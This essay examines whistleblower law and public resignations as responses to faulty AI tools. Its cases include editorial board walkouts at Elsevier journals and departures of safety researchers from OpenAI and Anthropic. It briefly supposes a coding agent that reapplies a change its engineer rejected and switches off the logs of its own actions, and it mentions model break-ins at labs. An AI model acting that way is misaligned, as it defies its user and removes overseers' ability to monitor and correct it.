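An American reporter whose newspaper's AI tool invents facts has more to lose and little more protection. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a private employer from firing a journalist who speaks out. SB 53 doesn't apply to a newspaper that only uses another company's model.

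In California, the reporter could safely tell a state agency that the tool broke a law, for example by misusing subscribers' data. A made-up quotation seriously violates journalistic standards but rarely breaks a law. In New York, the reporter could also safely disclose a danger to public health, such as a chatbot that gives readers the wrong dose of a medicine. Neither state's law would cover an ordinary complaint that the tool's summaries are bad.

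The federal bill would improve this somewhat. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that the bill is not limited to frontier developers or AI labs. It would cover a reporter at any newspaper, but again only for reports of breaches of federal law and substantial dangers. The bill also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, and a publisher might argue that its writing tool is one of those.

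Journalists may do better by complaining together. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act as a group over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and this can include speaking to the press. But in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station whose leaflets attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. So reporters who call an AI tool a threat to their jobs and professional reputations are safer than those who only tell the public that its writing is bad. A union contract may protect them further.

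### An engineer at a California frontier developer

The engineer has the most specific protection of the three, though it does not cover minor concerns. She can complain to her manager that her coding agent keeps restoring a change she has rejected, but no whistleblower law protects her if the agent is merely annoying and the company has broken no rule.

Suppose she finds that the agent has been switching off the logs that record its actions. If her employer is a large frontier developer and its published framework promises to keep those logs, she can report the breach to the state as an ordinary employee. If the framework doesn't promise this, she needs to be a covered employee and to show how the missing logs could lead to a catastrophe. A colleague on the safety team could try that more easily. A contractor doing the same work would have neither option in California unless a court decided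 that the contractor was legally an employee.

She may also find it hard to tell whether SB 53 covers her employer, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Kodama and Chen, writing in the same week, treated Google and Anthropic as covered too. The number of covered companies has very likely grown since, because newer models take more computing power to train.

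The table compares the three people under the laws in force in December 2026.

| What the person does | Unpaid British editor, Swiss publisher | US journalist | Engineer, California frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that a lawful tool works badly | No protection | None as a whistleblower; labour law may cover a group complaint | None as a whistleblower; labour law may cover a group complaint |
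| Reports a breach of the law to an authority | Against the university, but probably not the publisher | Yes in California and New York; varies elsewhere | Yes, including a breach of SB 53 |
| Reports a serious but lawful danger to an authority | Against the university, if the danger is to health, safety or the environment | Yes in New York; generally not in California | Only a catastrophic danger, and only as a covered employee |
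| Tells the press | Against the university, under strict conditions | Little, unless it is part of a labour dispute | Not under SB 53; labour law may cover a group complaint |

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Legal rights don't show what usually happens to people who report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where the record was unclear.

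At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. At least a third held a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. The main deterrents were fear of retaliation, social pressure, and doubt that anyone would act on the report. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation. At least 83 percent had gone outside by their final report, which suggests that many tried reporting internally and gave up.

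Between 57 and 67 percent of the people who reported suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half, but 17 to 30 percent benefited. Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random, so they couldn't choose ones that suited their argument, but they drew from lists of people whose reports had succeeded and become famous. Someone whose manager quietly buried a complaint would not appear on such lists, nor would most people who stayed anonymous. Dramatic retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy, so the true rate of retaliation could well be lower. The sample is also small. Even if it fairly represented all whistleblowers, 17 confirmed cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true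 rate anywhere between about 39 and 73 percent. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where secrecy laws create dangers that a publisher's staff don't face.

The study is most useful for showing what can happen and which obstacles recur. It gives weaker support for its ten recommendations because it doesn't compare people who had rewards or anonymity with people who didn't. Beri and Baker also rely on other research for some of the recommendations.

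One proposal would create a government office for AI whistleblowers that pays them a share of any penalty resulting from their report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent, and the proposed office would pay a larger share unless the penalties were very large. SB 53 pays no reward. Even if it paid 30 percent of its maximum penalty of $1 million, the whistleblower would receive $300,000, about a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

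The office would also take anonymous reports through a lawyer or a secure website, and advise people on whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach. The advice might be the most valuable part for someone unsure whether she is a covered employee. It could also help people under strain. In an earlier study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half reported stress-related health problems. Until such an office exists, Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before reporting, and note that many lawyers offer a free first consultation.

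### Objections to wider protection

Business groups have resisted even California's narrow approach. An Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business associations as opposed unless the sponsors amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. An engineer's report about a dangerous model might describe training methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Reporting to officials lowers the risk of exposing those secrets while still letting the engineer raise the concern. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. Federal trade secrets law also protects people who confidentially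 reveal a secret to the government to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an engineer reporting one would need a new exemption.

The security objection is stronger, because a public warning about a flaw could teach attackers how to use it. This is a good reason to send most reports to officials first, but it is less persuasive when the officials have done nothing. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. A law could go further and protect public warnings that a danger exists, but not publication of the technical details, which the public usually doesn't need.

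Some reports will be wrong, because employees often see only part of a system, and an alarming test result may have a harmless explanation that another team knows. Whistleblower laws typically protect honest mistakes as long as the person had reasonable grounds, because few people would report anything if they had to be certain. The EU Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports.

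Rewards could attract more bad reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little damage unless the authorities wrongly act on them, but they underrate the work of sorting reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded only 47 people. Its whistleblower office has had perhaps 30 to 50 staff, or 500 to 830 tips per person per year. An AI office with the same workload could easily miss an important report, and judging a claim about a model's behaviour may take scarcer expertise than judging one about a company's accounts.

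Employers also worry that staff who expect to lose their jobs for poor work will file a report first to protect themselves. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could still rebut the presumption with earlier performance reviews, so the rule would mainly hurt companies with no record of the problem from before the report.

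## What a resignation tells others and what it changes

Staff whose complaint no whistleblower law covers can still quit and say why. Outsiders then have to decide how much weight to give the resignation. Most people who saw Okun's announcement couldn't see AIRA's settings or his emails with the office. They did know that an editor had given up his post over the software, and people usually have a reason for doing that.

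Complaining takes little effort, so serious and trivial complaints can be hard to tell apart. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, which people with trivial complaints are less willing to make. But outsiders learn little from a resignation when leaving is so easy that people may do it over small annoyances. They also can't learn much from the silence of those who stay if leaving would be so harmful that even people with strong reasons don't resign.

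Even when someone gives up a lot by resigning, the resignation mainly shows that they are sincere. They can still be wrong about what happened or what caused it.

### An invented example

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 percent chance that a journal's software has a serious fault. If it does, an editor who uses the software has a 10 percent chance of resigning this year. If it doesn't, the editor has a 1 percent chance of resigning for some other reason.

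Suppose we follow one editor at each of 1,000 such journals. The software is faulty at 200 journals, where 20 editors resign, and sound at the other 800, where 8 resign. Of the 28 editors who resign, 20 worked with faulty software, so a resignation raises the estimated chance of a fault from 20 to about 71 percent.

| What outsiders see | Editors at faulty journals | Editors at sound journals | Chance of a serious fault |
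|---|---|---|---|
| The editor resigns, and 1 percent would do so without a fault | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| The editor resigns, and 5 percent would do so without a fault | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| The editor stays, and 1 percent would resign without a fault | 180 | 792 | 18.5% |

In the second row, editors have more reasons to leave that have nothing to do with the software, such as low pay or a quarrel with a manager. A resignation is therefore much weaker evidence that the software is faulty, even if the letter reads the same. The third row shows that one editor's decision to stay is hardly evidence at all, because most editors stay even when the software is faulty.

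However, many editors' decisions to stay can together be strong evidence against a fault. If ten editors use the software, decide independently, and exactly one resigns, the chance of a fault is about 51 percent. If one of 25 resigns, the chance is back to its starting value of about 20 percent, and with more editors it is lower still. A publisher with thousands of editors can therefore fairly say that one resignation doesn't prove much.

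But that reply works only if the other editors had a similar chance to notice the fault, because an editor whose invitations the software never cancelled has no reason to resign over it. Several editors who told The Transmitter that they hadn't had Okun's problems had handled few papers for the journal.

Group resignations also need careful interpretation. When forty editors sign one letter, a few may have seen the problem themselves while the rest trust them or want to show support, so the signatures don't represent forty separate discoveries.

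### The Journal of Human Evolution

On 26 December 2024, all but one member of the editorial board of the *Journal of Human Evolution* resigned from the journal, which is owned by Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers. According to Retraction Watch, the board's statement made an accusation about AI similar to Okun's. The editors said that in the autumn of 2023 Elsevier had begun using AI in production without telling them, and that article proofs came back without capital letters in the names of countries, sites and geological epochs, or italics for species names.

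The handling editors had already formatted those papers correctly, so the process had undone their work. The editors said the problem took six months of persistence to fix. They also said that AI processing was still reformatting manuscripts, sometimes changing their meaning, and that authors and editors had to check proofs closely to catch these changes.

Elsevier replied in January, "We do not use AI in our production processes," according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations*. The company said a new production workflow on trial at the journal had accidentally introduced the formatting errors, and that it had gone back to the old workflow in 2024 after the editors complained.

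The two sides agree that a change to production caused the errors, but they disagree about whether the change involved AI and whether the errors had stopped. Checking later proofs for missing capitals and italics could settle the second question fairly easily.

The editors also had several other reasons to leave. They said Elsevier had stopped paying for a copy editor and a special issues editor, made every editor sign a new contract each year, and wanted to replace the journal's two editors-in-chief with one. When they objected, the company offered to keep two at half the pay. They also thought the $3,990 fee for publishing an article was too high for many of their authors.

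These grievances make the departure weak evidence about AI in particular, since the board might well have resigned even without the formatting errors, but stronger evidence that its relationship with Elsevier had broken down. According to Elsevier, most of the editors' terms were due to end a few days later, at the end of 2024, so some of them gave up less by leaving than it might seem.

### When staff can't tell what is automated

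Either side could be honestly mistaken about the AI. An editor who opens a proof can see that the capital letters are gone but can't see what removed them. It might have been a language model, a simple script that applied the wrong style, or a person following bad instructions. Elsevier knows its own workflow better than the editors do, but its spokesperson may have to rely on what the production department says.

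People who resign over a tool therefore make claims about what they saw and why it happened. Their account of what they saw is usually more reliable, and they can support it with saved copies. Their explanation is often a guess. Okun knew that his invitations had disappeared, but he could not inspect the rule behind their disappearance.

Even if the denial that AI was involved is accurate, much of the complaint still applies. If an automated workflow removed formatting that an editor had approved, it overrode the editor, whatever kind of software it used. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made a similar point, asking whether anyone had looked critically at the results before the complaints arrived.

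If Elsevier's account of its trial is right, a promise to consult editors before introducing "AI" would not have covered the trial. The Politico union's clause on "new technology" might have. It would be safer still for a publisher to promise notice of any automatic process that can change text an editor has accepted.

### The Journal of Approximation Theory

In April 2026, 45 of the 48 board members of another Elsevier journal, the *Journal of Approximation Theory*, resigned over decisions they called "concerning and potentially detrimental", according to Retraction Watch's *45 editors resign from math journal*. A reader commented that the total eventually reached 51 because some editors sent their letters late.

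This dispute was about who runs the journal, and AI appears to have played little part. Paul Nevai had been an editor-in-chief since 1990. His term ended in December 2025, and Elsevier told him it would replace him. Nevai said the company had also increased its oversight, interfered in editorial decisions and tried to speed up production. He and his co-editor used to appoint the board, and he objected when Elsevier wanted editors from a wider range of countries.

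Elsevier replied that journals benefit from changing their editors, and that it had offered a one-year extension while both sides looked for successors. That is a reasonable position after 35 years. Nevai also had a personal stake, since he had expected to have his contract renewed and to choose when he retired. The other editors who left, at least 44 of them, weren't losing a post like his, so their departures are better evidence that the complaint was about more than his job.

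But the group's letter didn't specify which decisions were harmful, so someone at Elsevier who wanted to fix the problem would have had to get the details elsewhere. The *Human Evolution* editors were much more specific, naming a date, a type of error and its effect on papers.

### What happens to the journals

When an editorial board resigns, the publisher usually appoints a new one and keeps publishing the journal. The former editors sometimes start a rival journal. Researchers call the rival a breakaway journal and the original, disparagingly, a zombie journal.

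Van Walsum, Matthias and colleagues, in *When Editors Revolt*, collected 39 such pairs from 1989 to 2025 and assigned each case one or two motives based on what the editors said. Nearly all the disputes involved the business model, such as prices and fees, or governance, meaning who makes the decisions. Concerns about editorial standards became more common in the 2020s, and only one board cited its workload. Elsevier lost 13 of the 39 boards, and no breakaway joined any of the five largest publishers.

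The study has no separate category for automation. Software that overrides an editor would probably count under governance, and software that damages proofs under editorial standards. Sorting out why people left is hard even with their statements. The two coders disagreed fairly often about the second motive, though they settled every case by discussion.

Van Walsum and colleagues call the evidence on what happens afterwards "largely anecdotal". The earlier studies are small and don't quite agree:

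- In a 2013 comparison of ten cases, six of the new journals had a higher impact factor than the old one and four had a lower one (Inside Higher Ed). Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Todd Carpenter, who made the comparison, thought the wider effect of these revolts was "quite muted".
- A 2016 analysis by Mark Wilson found that most new journals did better than the old ones, according to Open Access Directory's *Journal declarations of independence*.
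- Siler (2025), in *The Diverging Fates of Breakaway and Zombie Journals*, compared three pairs before and after the split. The new journals quickly took business from the old ones, which published less, received fewer citations and attracted less prominent authors.

All three looked only at boards that managed to launch a replacement. Boards that simply scattered may have had less effect.

The best recent example comes from Okun's own field. In 2023 the editors of *NeuroImage*, an Elsevier journal, resigned together after a dispute about fees and founded *Imaging Neuroscience* with MIT Press. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) asked both publishers how the journals were doing. Elsevier said that submissions to *NeuroImage* had dropped and then recovered to their old level of 2,400 to 3,000 a year. *Imaging Neuroscience* received 865 submissions in 2025, more than the 750 forecast.

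A reader then posted figures from OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, which show that the two journals now have quite different authors.

| Year | *NeuroImage* articles | US / China share | *Imaging Neuroscience* articles | US / China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 768 | 47% / 15% | none | none |
| 2023 | 581 | 43% / 18% | 66 | 41% / 3% |
| 2024 | 461 | 27% / 42% | 359 | 54% / 4% |
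| 2025 | 671 | 29% / 34% | 446 | 51% / 5% |

On these figures, *NeuroImage* published about 360 American articles in 2022 and about 195 in 2025, when the new journal published about 227. A large share of the American authors seem to have followed the editors, while authors in China filled much of the space they left. Siler found a similar shift in linguistics and bibliometrics.

Elsevier told The Scholarly Kitchen that *NeuroImage* published 10 percent more articles in 2025 than before the board left, but OpenAlex's count for 2025 is 13 percent lower than its count for 2022. The two comparisons may cover different periods or types of article. Elsevier also said that citations had barely changed. Nick Lindsay of MIT Press objected that Elsevier's citation measure, for 2024, still covered many papers the old editors had accepted. Another reader found that the journal's impact factor had fallen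 from 7.4 to 4.5.

The *NeuroImage* editors created a cheaper journal that many of their colleagues use. It charges authors $1,400, about $2,000 less than *NeuroImage*, according to one of the comments. They don't seem to have changed the old journal's prices much, and Elsevier kept the title and most of its business.

None of these studies measured whether the publisher dropped the practice the editors had objected to. Elsevier says it restored the old workflow at the *Journal of Human Evolution* months before the board resigned. If so, the editors' complaints were enough to get the capital letters restored. The disputes over money and control were still unresolved when the editors resigned, and Elsevier appointed three new editors-in-chief.

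An individual editor like Okun has even less chance of starting a rival journal, but he can give other editors a reason to ask questions and authors a reason to think about where they submit.

### Departures from AI labs

Researchers who leave AI companies usually give up more than journal editors who resign, and they reach a much larger audience. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) quoted him when another safety researcher, Steven Adler, announced his departure. Adler called the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble.

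Others left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 without saying much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, suspected many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such a system and wasn't ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them, according to Fortune (2024). A run of departures may look like a single warning even when people left for different reasons.

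In October 2026, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, lists their motives. Some feared losing control of the technology, some opposed military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Most had known about the dangers of AI when they joined but had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

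People who resign have also differed in how much they explain. In late 2025 Dex Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive, quit Google DeepMind to work on reining in the industry he had promoted, telling TIME, "I only told half the story." In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had often seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving. That same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in the *New York Times* that she had resigned on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Readers could judge that decision for themselves, but Sharma's letter gave them almost nothing to check.

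### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew more attention than any other departure. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training models, had been there for four months after almost three years at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said staff at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

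Coxon seems unlikely to have resigned for financial gain. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as publicly.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and that more senior employees are more worried.

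But Coxon didn't reveal a hidden fault. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried about what competitive pressure would make it do later. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he gave no non-public information about what they did.

That criticism is fair, although a warning doesn't need secrets to be correct. Coxon's case differs from the invented example because he and his employer mostly agreed on the facts. The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. Coxon and Anthropic disagreed about what to do. Anthropic argues that a careful company should be among the leaders because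 its rivals would be worse. Coxon thinks the race will make even a careful company cut corners. Giving up his shares is good evidence that he means it, but it can't show which of them is right.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown that month.

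Coxon probably helped bring those calls forward, but he wasn't the only cause. In July, more than a thousand lab employees had asked for tools to slow AI development. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer had also alarmed many researchers at the labs.

### David Robinson and OpenAI

In early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit. He praised his former colleagues but argued that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" could not be careful enough (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

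Robinson was in a good position to judge. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). J. Nathan Matias considered him so pragmatic that people should take notice when he decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside (Matias (2026)). In terms of the invented example, Matias thinks Robinson was very unlikely to resign without a serious reason, which is useful information even though Matias is his friend.

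Other readers were less impressed. 凤凰网 quotes people who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. One joked that people find their moral compass once they are rich enough that their grandchildren won't need to work.

Disclosing a researcher's finances would help, but it wouldn't always count against them. A researcher who has sold everything can afford to leave, so leaving is a weaker signal. One who still holds a large stake would lose money by speaking out if the public believed the warning and the price fell. And someone who doesn't need the money may be freer to say what poorer colleagues also think.

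OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving live monitoring of its models. Those measures overlap with what Robinson asked for, but it isn't clear that any of them began because he left. They also don't slow the pace of launches, which was his main complaint. OpenAI had shelved a new model that week after it failed safety tests, but it did so before his essay came out.

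### Giving up influence to speak freely

People who stay can sometimes stop a bad decision before anyone outside hears of it. They can read logs, argue in meetings and write rules, as Robinson did. Once they leave, they lose access, and because AI is changing so fast, what they know is out of date within months. Their replacements may care less. Hirschman warned that an organisation that is easy to leave tends to lose its best critics first.

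But staying is useful only if someone acts on the advice. According to 不懂经, former staff interviewed by *New York Magazine* described leaders who listened attentively, promised to change, and then didn't. An employee in that position lends the company credibility and gets little in return. People can also easily overrate their influence when leaving would mean giving up a good salary.

Resigning gives staff less freedom to speak than people may expect, because confidentiality agreements still apply. Former staff can usually give their opinion of the company but not the evidence for it. This may be one reason public resignation letters are so general and critics complain that they contain nothing new. Some former staff have instead gone into independent auditing, where they may get access to companies' systems again.

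Employees can sometimes speak out without leaving. Hubinger and Marks criticised their own industry in public and apparently kept their jobs. But they mostly described general dangers that Anthropic's leaders also acknowledge. The company might be less tolerant of an employee who called a particular product unsafe.

Okun gave up very little influence by leaving, because he had asked for the one thing he wanted and been told it was impossible. Robinson gave up a good deal of it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on making models more capable, so he probably had little say over safety, and by resigning he reached more people than he could have from inside. I expect staying makes most sense for people who can point to a recent decision they changed.

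### What an organisation should do when someone resigns over a tool

A company can take a departing employee's account seriously without accepting it. In the invented example, there is a 29 percent chance that nothing is seriously wrong, but the 71 percent chance that something is wrong is far too high to ignore. The company can also find out much more than outsiders can.

The organization should first preserve the records, ideally the same day. In a case like Okun's, these would include the time of every invitation and cancellation, the software's settings on that date, and the emails with the office. At an AI company, they would include the model version, its permissions and logs of its actions. Software changes quickly, and routine deletion may remove the evidence before anyone decides whether to investigate.

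Then someone who doesn't run the tool should interview the person who left. The interviewer should ask what the person saw separately from what they think caused it, since the *Human Evolution* editors may have been right about what they saw but wrong about the cause. The interviewer should also ask whom they told, what answer they got, and what would have persuaded them to stay. The company shouldn't make the interview depend on a promise of silence. Some people will refuse to talk, and Frontiers can't force Okun to accept Fenter's offer of a discussion, but the records will still be available.

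Employers should ask the colleagues who stayed directly and in confidence, because their staying reveals little. Suppose the publisher in the example asks ten other editors who use the software. Each would have had a 30 percent chance of noticing the fault if it existed, and none would see a fault that wasn't there. If all ten say they have seen nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls from 71 percent to about 7 percent. If two of them describe the same problem, the publisher has something specific to fix. The publisher should also ask about the controls. If most editors don't know that they can pause invitations, Okun's trouble was not a one-off misunderstanding.

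The organisation should publish its findings, what was automated, who could have stopped it, and what will change by when. It should first show the leaver a draft and correct any factual mistakes. It can leave out personal details and trade secrets, but a bare denial or a vague accusation tends to make outsiders more suspicious. In early October OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that the kind of information mattered a lot, and that the company hadn't said enough to justify such a damaging step. OpenAI could have described the type of information without revealing any of it.

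A company should hold a full inquiry only when a resignation blames a particular tool or decision, since most people leave for a better job or because they are tired. A small case may take only an afternoon. Elsevier could have answered much of the *Human Evolution* complaint by showing one accepted manuscript beside its proof, with the author's permission, and naming the software used on it in between.
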